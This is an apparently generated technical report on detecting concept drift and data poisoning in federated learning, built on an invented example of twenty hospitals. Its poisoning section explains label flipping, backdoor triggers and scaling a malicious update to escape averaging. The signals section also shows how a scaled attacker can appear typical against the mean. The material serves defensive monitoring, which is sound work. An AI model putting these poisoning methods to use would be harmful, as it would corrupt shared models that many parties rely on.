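# Monitoring federated training for concept drift and data poisoning

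## How federated training works and what can go wrong in the data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results without ever handling the data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because the photos people take and the text they type are good training material but too private to collect. Google later used the method in its Gboard phone keyboard, and other groups have proposed it for hospitals, insurers and drug makers.

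Unlike an engineer who trains a model in a data centre, the operator of a federated server cannot look at the training data. If a client's data change during training, or somebody corrupts them on purpose, the operator has to infer this from what the client sends back. McMahan and colleagues give every client a fixed dataset in their experiments, and they list changing client datasets and clients that send corrupted updates among the practical issues beyond the scope of their work. Monitoring is meant to address those two issues while training runs.

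### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey, divides a typical round into five steps: the server selects clients, sends them the current model and a training program, waits while they train, combines what they return, and updates the shared model. The server usually combines the results by federated averaging, an algorithm from McMahan and colleagues.

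Write $w_t$ for the parameters of the shared model at the start of round $t$. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples. It starts from $w_t$, takes a small batch $b$ of its examples, and moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss $\ell$ (the measure of prediction error), with a step size $\eta$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

It repeats this for every batch, usually for several passes through its data, and returns the parameters $w_{t+1}^k$ at which it ends up. If all $K$ clients take part and hold $n$ examples between them, the server sets

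$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

so a client with twice the data counts twice as much. (The server cannot count the examples itself, so it has to take $n_k$ on trust as well.) For monitoring, the more convenient quantity is the update, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, which is the change that client $k$ proposes. Because the weights add up to one, the same rule reads

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

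McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the parameters of neural networks can produce a good model. They trained two digit-recognition models for 240 steps each, giving each model its own 600 images. When the models started from different random parameters, their average performed badly. When they started from the same parameters, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. Federated averaging starts all clients from the same parameters in every round, which also lets the monitor meaningfully compare the updates within a round.

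### Phones and organisations

How much the operator can learn from such comparisons depends on who the clients are. In cross-device training they are phones or sensors, up to $10^{10}$ of them according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*. The server selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 for a round, and 5% or more of those are likely to fail or drop out. Each device will probably take part only once in a training task, and the devices have no identifiers that the server can use. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar production system at Google. The server selects a few hundred phones from the tens of thousands that signal they are available, the phones take part anonymously, and the server abandons the round if too few report back in time.

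In cross-silo training, the clients are a few organisations that know each other. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) gives a range of two to a hundred, with each organisation expected to take part from beginning to end. Each client has a name and can keep information from one round to the next.

When the same named clients take part in every round, the operator can keep a history for each one and check whether its latest update resembles its previous fifty. A phone that takes part only once has no history, so the operator can only compare its update with those from other phones. An attacker with one phone among millions may have little effect, but an attacker inside one of twenty organisations contributes to every round and can adjust the attack as training goes on.

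### An invented example with twenty hospitals

In an invented example, twenty hospitals train a classifier that predicts from a chest X-ray whether the patient has pneumonia. There is one round an hour, and all twenty hospitals take part in every round. They hold about the same number of images, so each has a weight of 1/20.

Nothing much happens for a little over four days. Then, from round 100, two things change at once. Hospital 7 has honest drift, because it starts using a new scanner whose images differ in contrast and noise, though its radiologists label them as carefully as before. Hospital 12 is under a poisoning attack in which somebody flips labels, so that some X-rays with pneumonia go into training as healthy and some healthy ones as pneumonia. Every hour, the server receives only twenty long lists of numbers, two of which may have begun to look odd.

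### Drift

Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift*, define drift one client at a time. Let $P_c^{(t)}(x,y)$ be the distribution from which client $c$ gets its inputs $x$ and labels $y$ at time step $t$. There is concept drift at client $c$ and time $t$ if

$$P_c^{(t)}(x,y) \neq P_c^{(t-1)}(x,y)$$

A time step here is the interval at which new data may arrive, and it can span many rounds. The choice of interval affects whether the data count as drifting. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) point out in their survey, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, that two samples from the same source over the same period can differ in whether they show drift, merely because one is denser than the other. Suppose hospital 4 in the invented example X-rays emergencies by night and scheduled patients by day. Its data drift twice a day if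 the time step is an hour, but hardly at all if it is a week.

The joint distribution splits in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

and each kind of drift is a change in one of the pieces. A change in the inputs, $P(x)$, goes by the name of virtual drift: a hospital begins to screen older patients. A change in $P(y)$ is label drift, as when winter brings more pneumonia. Real drift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the relation between input and label. If the radiologists adopt a stricter criterion for pneumonia, the same image gets a different label than it would have got last month.

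Only real drift makes old data wrong. *FedDAA* (Peng and Tang, 2025) therefore trains a client with real drift on its current data only, while a client with virtual or label drift also keeps its earlier data. Real drift is also harder to detect. A change in the inputs can be detected without labels, but detecting a change in the relation between inputs and labels typically requires labelled data (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026, *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*).

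The categories overlap. Hospital 7's new scanner changes $P(x \mid y)$, since pneumonia now looks different on the image, which in turn changes $P(x)$. Peng and Tang would classify this as virtual drift, but it could become real drift if a pixel pattern that indicated disease on the old scanner is harmless noise on the new one.

Terms for drift vary confusingly from paper to paper. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists competing names for what this report calls real drift, including "concept shift", "conditional shift" and "population drift". *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts* (2026) uses "shift" for a difference across clients and "drift" for a change over rounds. *Shift Happens* (2025) at first uses "shift" for a sudden local change, such as one that follows the recalibration of a sensor, and "drift" for a slow one. Peng and Tang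 also count a difference between two clients at the same moment as concept drift. That difference is better called heterogeneity, at least when it is a lasting one between honest clients, because it is then no reason for alarm. If hospital 3 treats only children, its updates may look unusual in every round even though nothing is wrong.

Drifts also differ in how long they take and whether they recur. Cerqueira and colleagues mark the start of a drift as $d_s$ and its completion as $d_e$, and call $d_e - d_s$ its width. A sudden drift has width zero, as when the old scanner goes out of service on Monday night and the new one takes over. In a gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist for a while and the share of the new one grows, as it would if hospital 7 ran both scanners for a month. Cerqueira and colleagues separate this from incremental drift, in which a single distribution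 changes continuously, for example because a detector is ageing. Drift can also recur, typically with the seasons. A monitor that treats every winter as a new distribution, and discards what the model learned last winter, makes things worse.

Finally, drift may affect one client, some clients at different times, or all of them together. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes drift at different times as the more common pattern in sensor networks, such as traffic cameras at intersections that each have their own weather and light. Averages over all clients are a poor way to detect such drift. Jothimurugesan and colleagues looked at satellite images of buildings and land use from five world regions over 16 years. The mix of building types in Africa changed quickly while the worldwide mix hardly changed. After a large change in 2014, a model trained on the worldwide data reached only 48% accuracy on Africa,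 against 66% on the rest of the world. When all clients drift at once, comparing them with one another might not reveal the change. If all twenty hospitals changed scanners on the same day, for example, the operator would have to compare each hospital with its own past.

One more use of the word has nothing to do with changing data. In the literature on optimisation, "client drift" refers to local models that pull apart during a round because the clients' data differ. *FedEve* (2025) gives a precise version. Let $S$ be the set of clients in a round, $x_k^*$ the parameters that suit client $k$ best, and $x_S^*$ those that suit all of $S$ jointly. Client drift means that

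$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S} x_k^* \neq x_S^*$$

so the average of the individual best answers misses the best joint answer. This happens with perfectly stable data. It matters to a monitor all the same, because it spreads honest updates out. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, likewise trace differences in the direction of clients' updates to heterogeneity between them. Hospital 7's new direction has to stand out against that background.

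### Poisoning

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a client's training data but leaves the training program alone. In model poisoning, the attacker manipulates the update directly, regardless of the data, which allows more freedom. *SoK*, a benchmark of attacks and defences (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), lists some of the simpler options, such as sending random numbers or reversing the sign of the honest update. A more ambitious attacker trains a malicious model and scales up the update so that averaging does not dilute it. With twenty equally weighted hospitals, multiplying an update by 20 exactly cancels its 1/20 weight in the average. Zhang and colleagues class attacks that tamper with both the data and the update as hybrid.

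Every data-poisoning attack results in an altered update, so data poisoning is formally a special case of model poisoning. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* conjectures that model poisoning is provably stronger, but leaves open how much of its effect an attacker could achieve by changing only the data.

Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack tries to make the model worse in general, while a targeted attack changes its behaviour on a few chosen inputs and keeps it accurate everywhere else. The best-known targeted attack is the backdoor, in which the attacker adds a mark, called the trigger, to training images and relabels them so that the trained model gives the attacker's answer whenever the mark appears. In the survey's example, a small visual artefact makes the model classify green cars as birds. The trigger can also be a natural feature. An attacker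 might train the model to misclassify all green cars, which removes the need to alter images later. Because a backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged, monitoring accuracy alone may not detect it.

The attack on hospital 12 is label flipping. Zhang and colleagues distinguish variants in which the attacker replaces a label at random, inverts the order of the classes, or assigns one particular label, and the technique can serve either aim. For two classes the effect is easy to write down. If the attacker flips each label with probability $\rho$, the chance that an image $x$ carries the label "pneumonia" becomes

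$$P'(1 \mid x) = (1-\rho)\,P(1 \mid x) + \rho\,\bigl(1 - P(1 \mid x)\bigr)$$

As a hypothetical example, if 10% of hospital 12's X-rays show pneumonia and an attacker flips 30% of all labels at random, the recorded share of pneumonia rises to 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 90% = 34%. This attack is easy to detect if someone monitors that share, because it more than triples. If the attacker instead flips equal numbers of labels in each direction, the share stays at 10%.

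The formula describes a change in $P(y \mid x)$ with the images unchanged, so label flipping meets the definition of real drift, which does not depend on intent. *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts* names adversarial activity among the causes of distribution shift, along with user behaviour and environment.

### Faults with no attacker behind them

An accident can corrupt the data in the same way as an attack. Suppose, in the same invented example, that nobody attacks hospital 12, but an upgrade of its record system swaps two diagnosis codes for some patients. If the same labels end up wrong, the training data are identical to the poisoned data. The training program uses only the data, so the update is also identical, apart from the effect of the random batch order. The operator therefore cannot tell from the update whether the cause was an attack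 or an accident.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* treats noisy data and distorted updates as "mild forms" of poisoning and says these failures may be more common than attacks, though generally less damaging. Its examples include users who mislabel an item by tapping the wrong button, low-resolution cameras whose output the software scales up, and preprocessing bugs that invert the pixels of an image. In a data centre, an engineer would find inverted pixels by looking at a few images, but this check isn't possible on a federated server because it doesn't hold the images.

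### Privacy techniques, and the time there is to decide

The updates may also be hidden from the monitor. An update can reveal things about the data behind it, so many systems add privacy protection beyond keeping the raw data with the clients. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of many clients' updates, so a monitor cannot inspect the individual $\Delta_k$, which would be the most useful to see. Differential privacy is a guarantee that one participant's data barely change what the system releases; in federated training, the server can provide it by capping the size of each update and adding random noise to the total. A trusted execution environment is hardware that runs a fixed, checkable program on data that the machine's operator cannot read. According to the 2019 survey, nobody has yet shown such hardware to be reliably free of exploits.

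In federated training, "real time" means reaching a decision about each round before the server merges the updates or soon afterwards, rather than within milliseconds. A check before the merge can keep a bad update out of the shared model. Checking afterwards avoids delaying the merge, but any bad update is already in the model, which the server sends to every client in the next round. There may also be nothing left to examine by then, because in the system that Bonawitz and colleagues describe, the server combines updates in memory as they arrive and keeps no log of what each phone sent.

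The length of a round varies widely. The 2019 survey gives 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days as typical for phones, or about nine seconds to half an hour per round. The twenty hospitals have an hour per round. A computer can easily compare twenty updates in that time, but it may not be enough to find the person at hospital 7 who knows about the scanner.

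## Choosing what the server records each round

Much of the monitoring in federated-learning frameworks covers the machines rather than the data. *Monitoring*, a page in NVIDIA's FLARE documentation, lists job events, resource use and network statistics, and leaves training metrics to other tools. *Flower Hub* (2026) describes a benchmarking platform that times the rounds and measures communication and memory use, but each application has to supply its own loss and accuracy figures. The operator can see from machine figures that hospital 12 has dropped out, but not that its labels are wrong. To check for problems in the data, the operator can compute signals from the updates, ask the clients for their loss and accuracy, test the clients' models on other data, or ask for summaries of the clients' data.

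### Signals computed from the updates

The simplest signal is the length of an update. If $\Delta_{k,j}$ is the change that client $k$ proposes to parameter $j$, the length is

$$\lVert \Delta_k \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_j \Delta_{k,j}^2}$$

An update may be long because the shared model fits the client's data badly, because the client took more training steps than the others, or because an attacker scaled it up. *Fractional Order Federated Learning for Battery Electric Vehicle Energy Consumption Modeling* (2026) summarizes the lengths in each round by their mean and by their standard deviation divided by a mean, which measures how much the clients differ.

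Length carries no information about direction. If an attacker reverses the sign of an update, its length stays exactly the same. The operator can measure direction by the cosine of the angle between an update and some centre $m$ of all the updates:

$$\cos(\Delta_k, m) = \frac{\Delta_k \cdot m}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between a client's update and the centre of the round's updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The centre should be robust, meaning that a few bad updates cannot move it far. One option is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value for each parameter separately.

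In the invented example, the model has only two parameters, and five hospitals send the updates below. Their coordinate-wise median is (0.9, 0.1), and their mean is (0.56, 0.24).

| Hospital | Update | Length | Cosine with median | Cosine with mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| B | (0.9, 0.0) | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| C | (1.1, −0.1) | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Hospital 7 | (0.6, 0.9) | 1.08 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
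| Hospital 12 | (−0.8, 0.3) | 0.85 | −0.89 | −0.72 |

The update lengths range only from 0.85 to 1.10, so they don't reveal either unusual hospital. The cosines with the median separate both from the other three. With the mean as the centre, hospital 7 (0.84) is hard to distinguish from hospital C (0.88), because the two unusual updates have pulled the mean towards hospital 7. If hospital 12 multiplies its update by ten, the median doesn't move, but the mean moves to (−0.88, 0.78). Hospital 12, the attacker, then looks typical, with a cosine of 0.93 with the mean, while hospital A, which is honest, looks like the attacker at −0.68.

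The operator can also compute $\cos(\Delta_j, \Delta_k)$ for every pair of updates to find groups of clients with similar updates. Two hospitals that had bought the same scanner might send updates that resemble each other more than the rest, and so might several fake clients under one attacker's control. Here hospitals 7 and 12 have a cosine of −0.23, so they don't form a group. Twenty hospitals make 190 pairs, which a computer can compare quickly, but 5,000 phones make about 12.5 million.

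A two-dimensional example makes the cosine seem more useful than it is. In a model with a million parameters, two random directions typically have a cosine of around 0.001 in magnitude, and honest clients with different data may also have low cosines with each other. A value of 0.64 is therefore suspicious only if hospital 7 usually scores higher. *FLAegis* (2025) also cites work suggesting that plain cosines can be similar for honest and malicious clients, particularly when attackers craft updates that imitate honest directions. One remedy is to measure a smaller part of the model. For language models with millions or billions of parameters, *FedLNS* (2026) uses only the changes in the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, and compares them with a robust reference built from earlier clients.

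The last layer of a classifier is another good place to look, because it has separate parameters for each class. For class $c$ these are a weight vector $v_c$ and a single number $b_c$, the bias. Let $h(x)$ be the embedding of image $x$, that is, the list of numbers that the rest of the network passes to the last layer, and let $p_c(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to class $c$. With the usual cross-entropy loss, one training step on all the client's data changes the parameters by

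$$\Delta b_{k,c} = \eta\,(q_{k,c} - \bar p_{k,c}), \qquad \Delta v_{k,c} = \frac{\eta}{n_k} \sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \bigl(\mathbf{1}[y_i = c] - p_c(x_i)\bigr)\, h(x_i)$$

where $q_{k,c}$ is the share of examples with label $c$, $\bar p_{k,c}$ is the average probability that the model gives to that class, and $\mathbf{1}[y_i = c]$ is 1 if example $i$ has label $c$ and 0 otherwise. The bias therefore moves in proportion to the gap between the recorded share and the predicted one. If the attacker raises hospital 12's recorded share of pneumonia from 10% to 34%, and the model still predicts 10%, the pneumonia bias moves by $0.24\eta$ in a step that would otherwise leave it where it was. If the attacker flips equal numbers of labels in both directions, the bias hardly moves, but the weight vector still does, because some images that look like pneumonia now count as healthy. After many small steps both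 formulas are only approximate.

### Loss and accuracy that clients report

Each client can measure how well the shared model fits its data before local training, and how well its own model fits them afterwards:

$$L_k^{\text{pre}} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \ell(w_t; x_i, y_i), \qquad L_k^{\text{post}} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \ell(w_{t+1}^k; x_i, y_i)$$

The client should keep the $r$ examples out of training, since a large network can memorise wrong labels and then have a very low loss on them. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is easier to interpret than the loss, but it doesn't change when the model still answers correctly but with less confidence.

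A jump in $L_k^{\text{pre}}$ means the shared model no longer fits the client's current data. Either hospital 7 or hospital 12 could cause one. Training on images from the new scanner may bring the loss down again, but no model can learn random flips. Suppose an X-ray fully determines the correct diagnosis and the attacker flips 30% of labels at random. On fresh examples with such labels, no model can have an expected accuracy above 70%, or an expected cross-entropy loss below $-0.3\ln 0.3 - 0.7\ln 0.7 \approx 0.61$. If the attacker instead swaps every label, the pattern is perfectly learnable and $L_k^{\text{post}}$ can be low. Both losses can also stay flat when a few images carry a backdoor, or when the data drift towards cases the model already handles well.

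Collecting performance metrics from clients adds little overhead. *AntiFLipper* (2025), a defence against label flipping, adds only one reported accuracy value per client, and the server doesn't need to inspect the updates or have its own data. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026), every client sends its training metrics to MLflow, an experiment-tracking program, during each round so that the operator can compare sites while training runs.

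### Tests of a client's model on other data

If the server has $m$ labelled examples of its own, it can test each client's model without relying on the client's report:

$$T_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(w_{t+1}^k; x_j^{\text{srv}}, y_j^{\text{srv}})$$

The server should also record accuracy for each class, because a model that misses pneumonia can still score well overall if most X-rays are from healthy patients. Test accuracy won't reveal a backdoor unless some test images contain the trigger.

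The test set is the main difficulty. The local model of hospital 3, the children's hospital, may do badly on a server's adult X-rays even though the hospital's data are fine. In *Federated Behavioural Planes*, Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues (2024) found that honest clients with unusual data sometimes performed consistently badly, and that predictive performance alone did not reliably identify the malicious ones. They note that this contradicts earlier studies. An operator without suitable data could follow *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), where the server measures the loss of each client's model on a synthetic dataset, but the result then depends on how closely the synthetic examples resemble real ones.

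The other clients can also do the testing. Let $T_{jk}$ be the loss of client $k$'s model on client $j$'s data. One dishonest tester can't easily distort the median of $T_{jk}$ over all $j$. A second children's hospital in the network would also give hospital 3's model a fairer test. Twenty hospitals would run 380 tests per round, so testing once a day or after an alert may be better.

### Plotting client behaviour over rounds

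Two models can have the same test loss and make entirely different mistakes. Fenoglio and colleagues therefore keep the error on every server-held example instead of averaging. For client $k$ with model $f_k$, they compute

$$e_k = \psi\bigl(\bigl[f_k(x_j) - y_j\bigr]_{j=1}^{m}\bigr)$$

where $\psi$ is a method that compresses the $m$ errors to two coordinates. Each client becomes a point on a plane, and its points from successive rounds form a path. Clients that make similar mistakes on the same examples end up near each other.

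They plot a second plane to show how the models reach their answers. It uses counterfactuals: for each test example $x_j$, a generator looks for the smallest change that would make the client's model give a different answer,

$$a_{k,j} = \arg\min_{x'} \lVert x_j - x' \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad f_k(x') \neq f_k(x_j)$$

For an X-ray, a counterfactual might be the smallest change to the image that switches the prediction from "pneumonia" to "healthy". The server measures the distance between each pair of clients' counterfactuals, for instance with the Wasserstein distance (roughly, how far one set of points has to move to match the other). It then compresses each client's list of distances to two coordinates.

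Fenoglio and colleagues trained on a breast-cancer dataset and a reduced set of handwritten digits, with five honest clients and one attacker, and plotted the last 15 rounds. The honest clients formed a cluster. An attacker who sent the previous shared model with added noise wandered randomly around the server's path. An attacker who reversed the server's last update moved in the opposite direction to the server in every round. The shape of the path can therefore suggest the kind of attack, which a single score per round cannot do. Fenoglio and colleagues also use the planes to compute weights for combining the updates.

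The method needs examples held on the server and a counterfactual generator trained alongside the classifier, though on three datasets the classifier was about as accurate with the generator as without it. The plotted experiments involve attackers, not honest clients whose data change, so they don't show what hospital 7's path would look like. $\psi$ also has to stay fixed across all the rounds an operator plots, or the points may move only because the axes have changed.

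### Summaries of the data

Clients can instead describe their data directly. The obvious summaries are the share of each label, the average embedding, and statistics of individual features:

$$q_{k,c} = \frac{n_{k,c}}{n_k}, \qquad \mu_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} h(x_i), \qquad s_{k,j}^2 = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} (x_{i,j} - \bar x_{k,j})^2$$

Here $n_{k,c}$ is the number of examples with label $c$, and $s_{k,j}^2$ is the variance of feature $j$ around its mean $\bar x_{k,j}$. For X-rays, useful features are the average brightness, contrast and noise of an image. With these, the server would detect hospital 7's new scanner on the first day, without labels. The embeddings should come from a model that stays fixed during training, because the shared model changes every round and would shift the averages even if the data did not change.

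None of these three summaries detects balanced label flips, but averages per class can. Suppose hospital 12 has 1,000 X-rays, 100 of them with pneumonia, and the attacker flips 30 random labels in each direction. The recorded pneumonia class now consists of 70 sick and 30 healthy patients. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the true average embeddings of the sick and the healthy, the gap between the recorded averages shrinks to

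$$\Bigl(\frac{70}{100} - \frac{30}{900}\Bigr)(\mu_1 - \mu_0) \approx 0.67\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

so a third of the difference between the classes disappears.

*Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts* sets out what a good summary, or profile, should satisfy. The distance between two profiles $d_1$ and $d_2$ should match the distance $D$ between the underlying distributions $P_1$ and $P_2$, up to an average error $\xi$:

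$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\bigl|\,\lVert d_1 - d_2 \rVert - D(P_1, P_2)\,\bigr|\,\Bigr] \le \xi$$

The profile should be partly computable without labels, include enough random noise to limit the effect of any single example, and be small. The profiles in the paper contain at most 0.35% as many numbers as the model. Their accuracy is less impressive. On handwritten digits, the paper gives 0.54 as an upper bound on the error $\xi$ when $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which never exceeds 1. An error that large could hide considerable drift.

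Some checks belong before the first round. *CADRE* (Hiniduma, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes customisable checks of data quality that respect the limits on access to clients' data. *Data readiness*, a guide from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, advises recording the version of the data format, the validation result and any known quality problems before a participant joins a test on representative data. It also recommends that each participant first train a model alone. If hospital 12 can't learn the task from its own data at that stage, the operator shouldn't assume that its poor results in later rounds come from an attack.

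### Privacy costs and dishonest clients

Every signal takes something from the client's privacy, and many of them depend on the client's honesty.

| Signal | Privacy cost | Can a dishonest client falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Length, cosine, pairwise similarity | High: the server needs the individual update | The server does the calculation, but the client can craft the update |
| Last-layer change per class | High: it also gives away approximate label shares | As above |
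| Reported loss and accuracy | Low: a few numbers per round | Yes, by sending any number |
| Test on server-held data | High: the server needs the individual model | Only by sending a model that behaves well on the test |
| Test on other clients | Higher still: other clients receive the model | As above, and the testers can lie too |
| Label counts | Moderate: for a hospital, they are disease rates | Yes |
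| Average embeddings | Moderate, but high for small groups: the average of one image is that image's embedding | Yes |
| Feature statistics | Moderate: they describe the patients or the equipment | Yes |

Researchers disagree about how much an individual update reveals. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, accept that updates can reveal training data, especially when a malicious server manipulates the model to make them more revealing. But they find that such attacks cannot be both highly effective and hard to detect, particularly under realistic training conditions. Adding noise can make summaries less revealing. *Data Quality in Federated Health Networks* reports a proof of concept in which each site computes quality metrics locally and shares only differentially private results.

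The risk of falsified reports depends on what the attacker controls. If an attacker can edit hospital 12's labels but not its training program, the program still reports accurate statistics about the corrupted data. An attacker who controls the program can repeat last month's figures. *Extending FAIR Principles with Observability for Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2026) presents a dashboard that shows signed evidence about each participant's data instead of the raw data, but signatures don't prevent this kind of falsification, because they prove only who sent a figure and that nobody changed it on the way. A sensible record therefore combines client reports with at least one signal that the server computes itself. If a hospital reports an unchanged loss while its update has reversed direction, the mismatch is worth investigating.

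### FedMon and a health-data system

*FedMon* (Symeonides, Trihinas and Nikolaidis, 2024) describes a monitoring toolkit built on the open-source framework Flower. The toolkit samples processor, memory and network use every five seconds by default, and logs accuracy, loss and training time for each round. Prometheus, a database for time-stamped measurements, stores the resource data, and an analysis library joins it to the training metrics after the run.

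In one trial, ten clients trained on 6,000 handwritten digits each. The researchers then redistributed the images so that one client held most of them, and the average round took longer because the others had to wait for that client. Training time can therefore indicate a change in how much data a client has, but not whether the labels are right. The FedMon paper argues that operators should monitor drift, skew and staleness in the data, yet the only dataset metrics it lists are loading time and dataset size. It leaves the detection of malicious clients to future work.

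A cross-silo system for healthcare, also built with Flower, used Prometheus to record accuracy, loss and the Matthews correlation coefficient in real time, and Grafana, a dashboard program, to display them. Its developers tested it with five clients on synthetic data from LETHE, a European project on dementia prevention, and gave one client a heavily imbalanced dataset. The coefficient is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing, which makes it useful when one class is rare. If 10% of X-rays show pneumonia, a model that labels every X-ray healthy is 90% accurate but scores 0 on this measure.

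The federated model reached an accuracy of 0.754 (0.806 for the baseline model), a loss of 0.545 (0.416) and a coefficient of 0.349 (0.445). The coefficient rose from 0.111 to 0.349 when the developers customised federated averaging to account for label distributions as well as dataset sizes. To detect drift, the system applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples, and displays a visual alert. This shows that a feature-drift alarm can run inside an ordinary monitoring stack. The developers did not establish how different kinds of feature drift affect the model, so operators cannot yet judge from an alert how much harm to expect.

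### A minimal set of signals

For either kind of training, the server first has to log what happens in each round. *Federated Learning on the American Science Cloud using APPFL* (2026) describes training across research facilities where each site monitors only its own jobs, so no single party can reconstruct which site was late or caused a failure. It calls for a standard record of round events, participation, the origin of updates and communication times. APPFL's *HiveWatch* already logs round starts, client updates, round summaries and failures.

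In a cross-silo run like the one with twenty hospitals, a reasonable minimum per client and round is:

- whether it took part, how many examples it used and how long it trained;
- the length of its update and the cosine with the coordinate-wise median;
- the change in the last-layer bias for each class;
- its reported loss before and after training, on examples kept out of training;
- the accuracy of its model for each class on server-held data, if the server has any.

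With two classes, that makes eleven numbers per hospital per round, or 5,280 a day for the network. Once a day, each hospital could add its label shares, a few image statistics and the average embedding per class, with noise to protect small groups. The operator can leave pairwise comparisons, tests on other clients and behavioural planes until something looks wrong, provided it still has the updates.

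In a cross-device run, the server has no history for individual phones, and secure aggregation may hide their updates. The minimum to record is the number of phones that started and finished, the length of the combined update and its cosine similarity to the previous round's, the shared model's accuracy per class on a fixed test set, and the distribution of the phones' losses before training. To provide that distribution without revealing individual losses to the server, each phone can send a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position for its range of losses, and the sum of the lists is a histogram. Suppose that 20 phones out of 1,000 drift and their loss rises from 0.3 to 1.5. The average rises only from 0.300 to 0.324, which might look like noise, but the histogram shows 20 phones in a range that was empty the round before.

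## Detecting drift in the clients' data

Suppose the server records the shared model's loss on each client's current data in every round. To detect drift, it needs a rule for deciding when a client's series of losses has changed. The simplest rule raises an alarm when a single reading lies far outside the usual range. This detects large jumps quickly, but it ignores all earlier readings, so a moderate rise can last for days without triggering an alarm. Sequential detection instead adds up the evidence from successive rounds.

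### The cumulative-sum chart

The standard method is the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Let $L_t$ be a hospital's loss in round $t$, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of its loss during a period without drift. The standardised reading is $x_t = (L_t - \mu)/\sigma$. The chart starts at $S_0 = 0$, and in every round

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

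It raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$.

Bourazas (2026) explains why the formula has these parts in the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*. A plain sum of the readings would wander further and further from zero by chance, even without drift. Subtracting the allowance $k$ in each round pulls the sum down unless the readings average more than $k$. The reset to zero keeps a long quiet period from offsetting a later rise.

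In the invented example, hospital 7's new scanner raises its standardised loss by 1.5 on average from round 100. With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, the chart might develop as follows:

| Round | Reading $x_t$ | Sum $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 98 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 99 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 101 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 102 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 103 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 104 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| 105 | 2.6 | 6.3 (alarm) |

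No single reading reaches three standard deviations above the mean, so a rule with that threshold would not yet have raised an alarm. The chart also estimates that the change began in the round after the sum was last at zero, here round 100. Whoever calls hospital 7 can then ask what changed on the morning of that round.

### False alarms and detection delay

The average run length is the mean number of rounds until an alarm. Without drift it should be long, and after a drift it should be short. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives both:

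$$\text{ARL} \approx \frac{e^{2k(h+1.166)} - 2k(h+1.166) - 1}{2k^2}$$

With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, the formula gives a false alarm about every 940 rounds, or every 39 days at one round an hour. Replacing $k$ with $k - \delta$ gives the detection delay after a lasting rise of $\delta$ standard deviations. For hospital 7, $\delta = 1.5$, so $k - \delta = -1$ and the delay is about 5.7 rounds. When $\delta$ equals $k$, the formula would divide by zero. *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components* (Chen, Yang and Yao, 2018) gives the delay in that case as $(h+1.166)^2$ for standardised readings.

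The approximation is good enough for planning. According to a table in Bourazas's slides, a chart with $k = 0.5$ needs $h = 5.071$ for one false alarm in 1,000 rounds, and the formula gives 1,008 rounds for those settings.

The advantage over the single-reading rule depends on the size of the drift:

| Lasting rise, in standard deviations | CUSUM: mean rounds to alarm | Single reading above 3: mean rounds to alarm |
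|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 938 | 741 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 161 |
| 1 | 10.3 | 44 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 15 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2 |

The CUSUM raises fewer false alarms than the single-reading rule and still detects hospital 7's drift in well under half the time. The single-reading rule is a little faster only for very large jumps, so running both makes sense.

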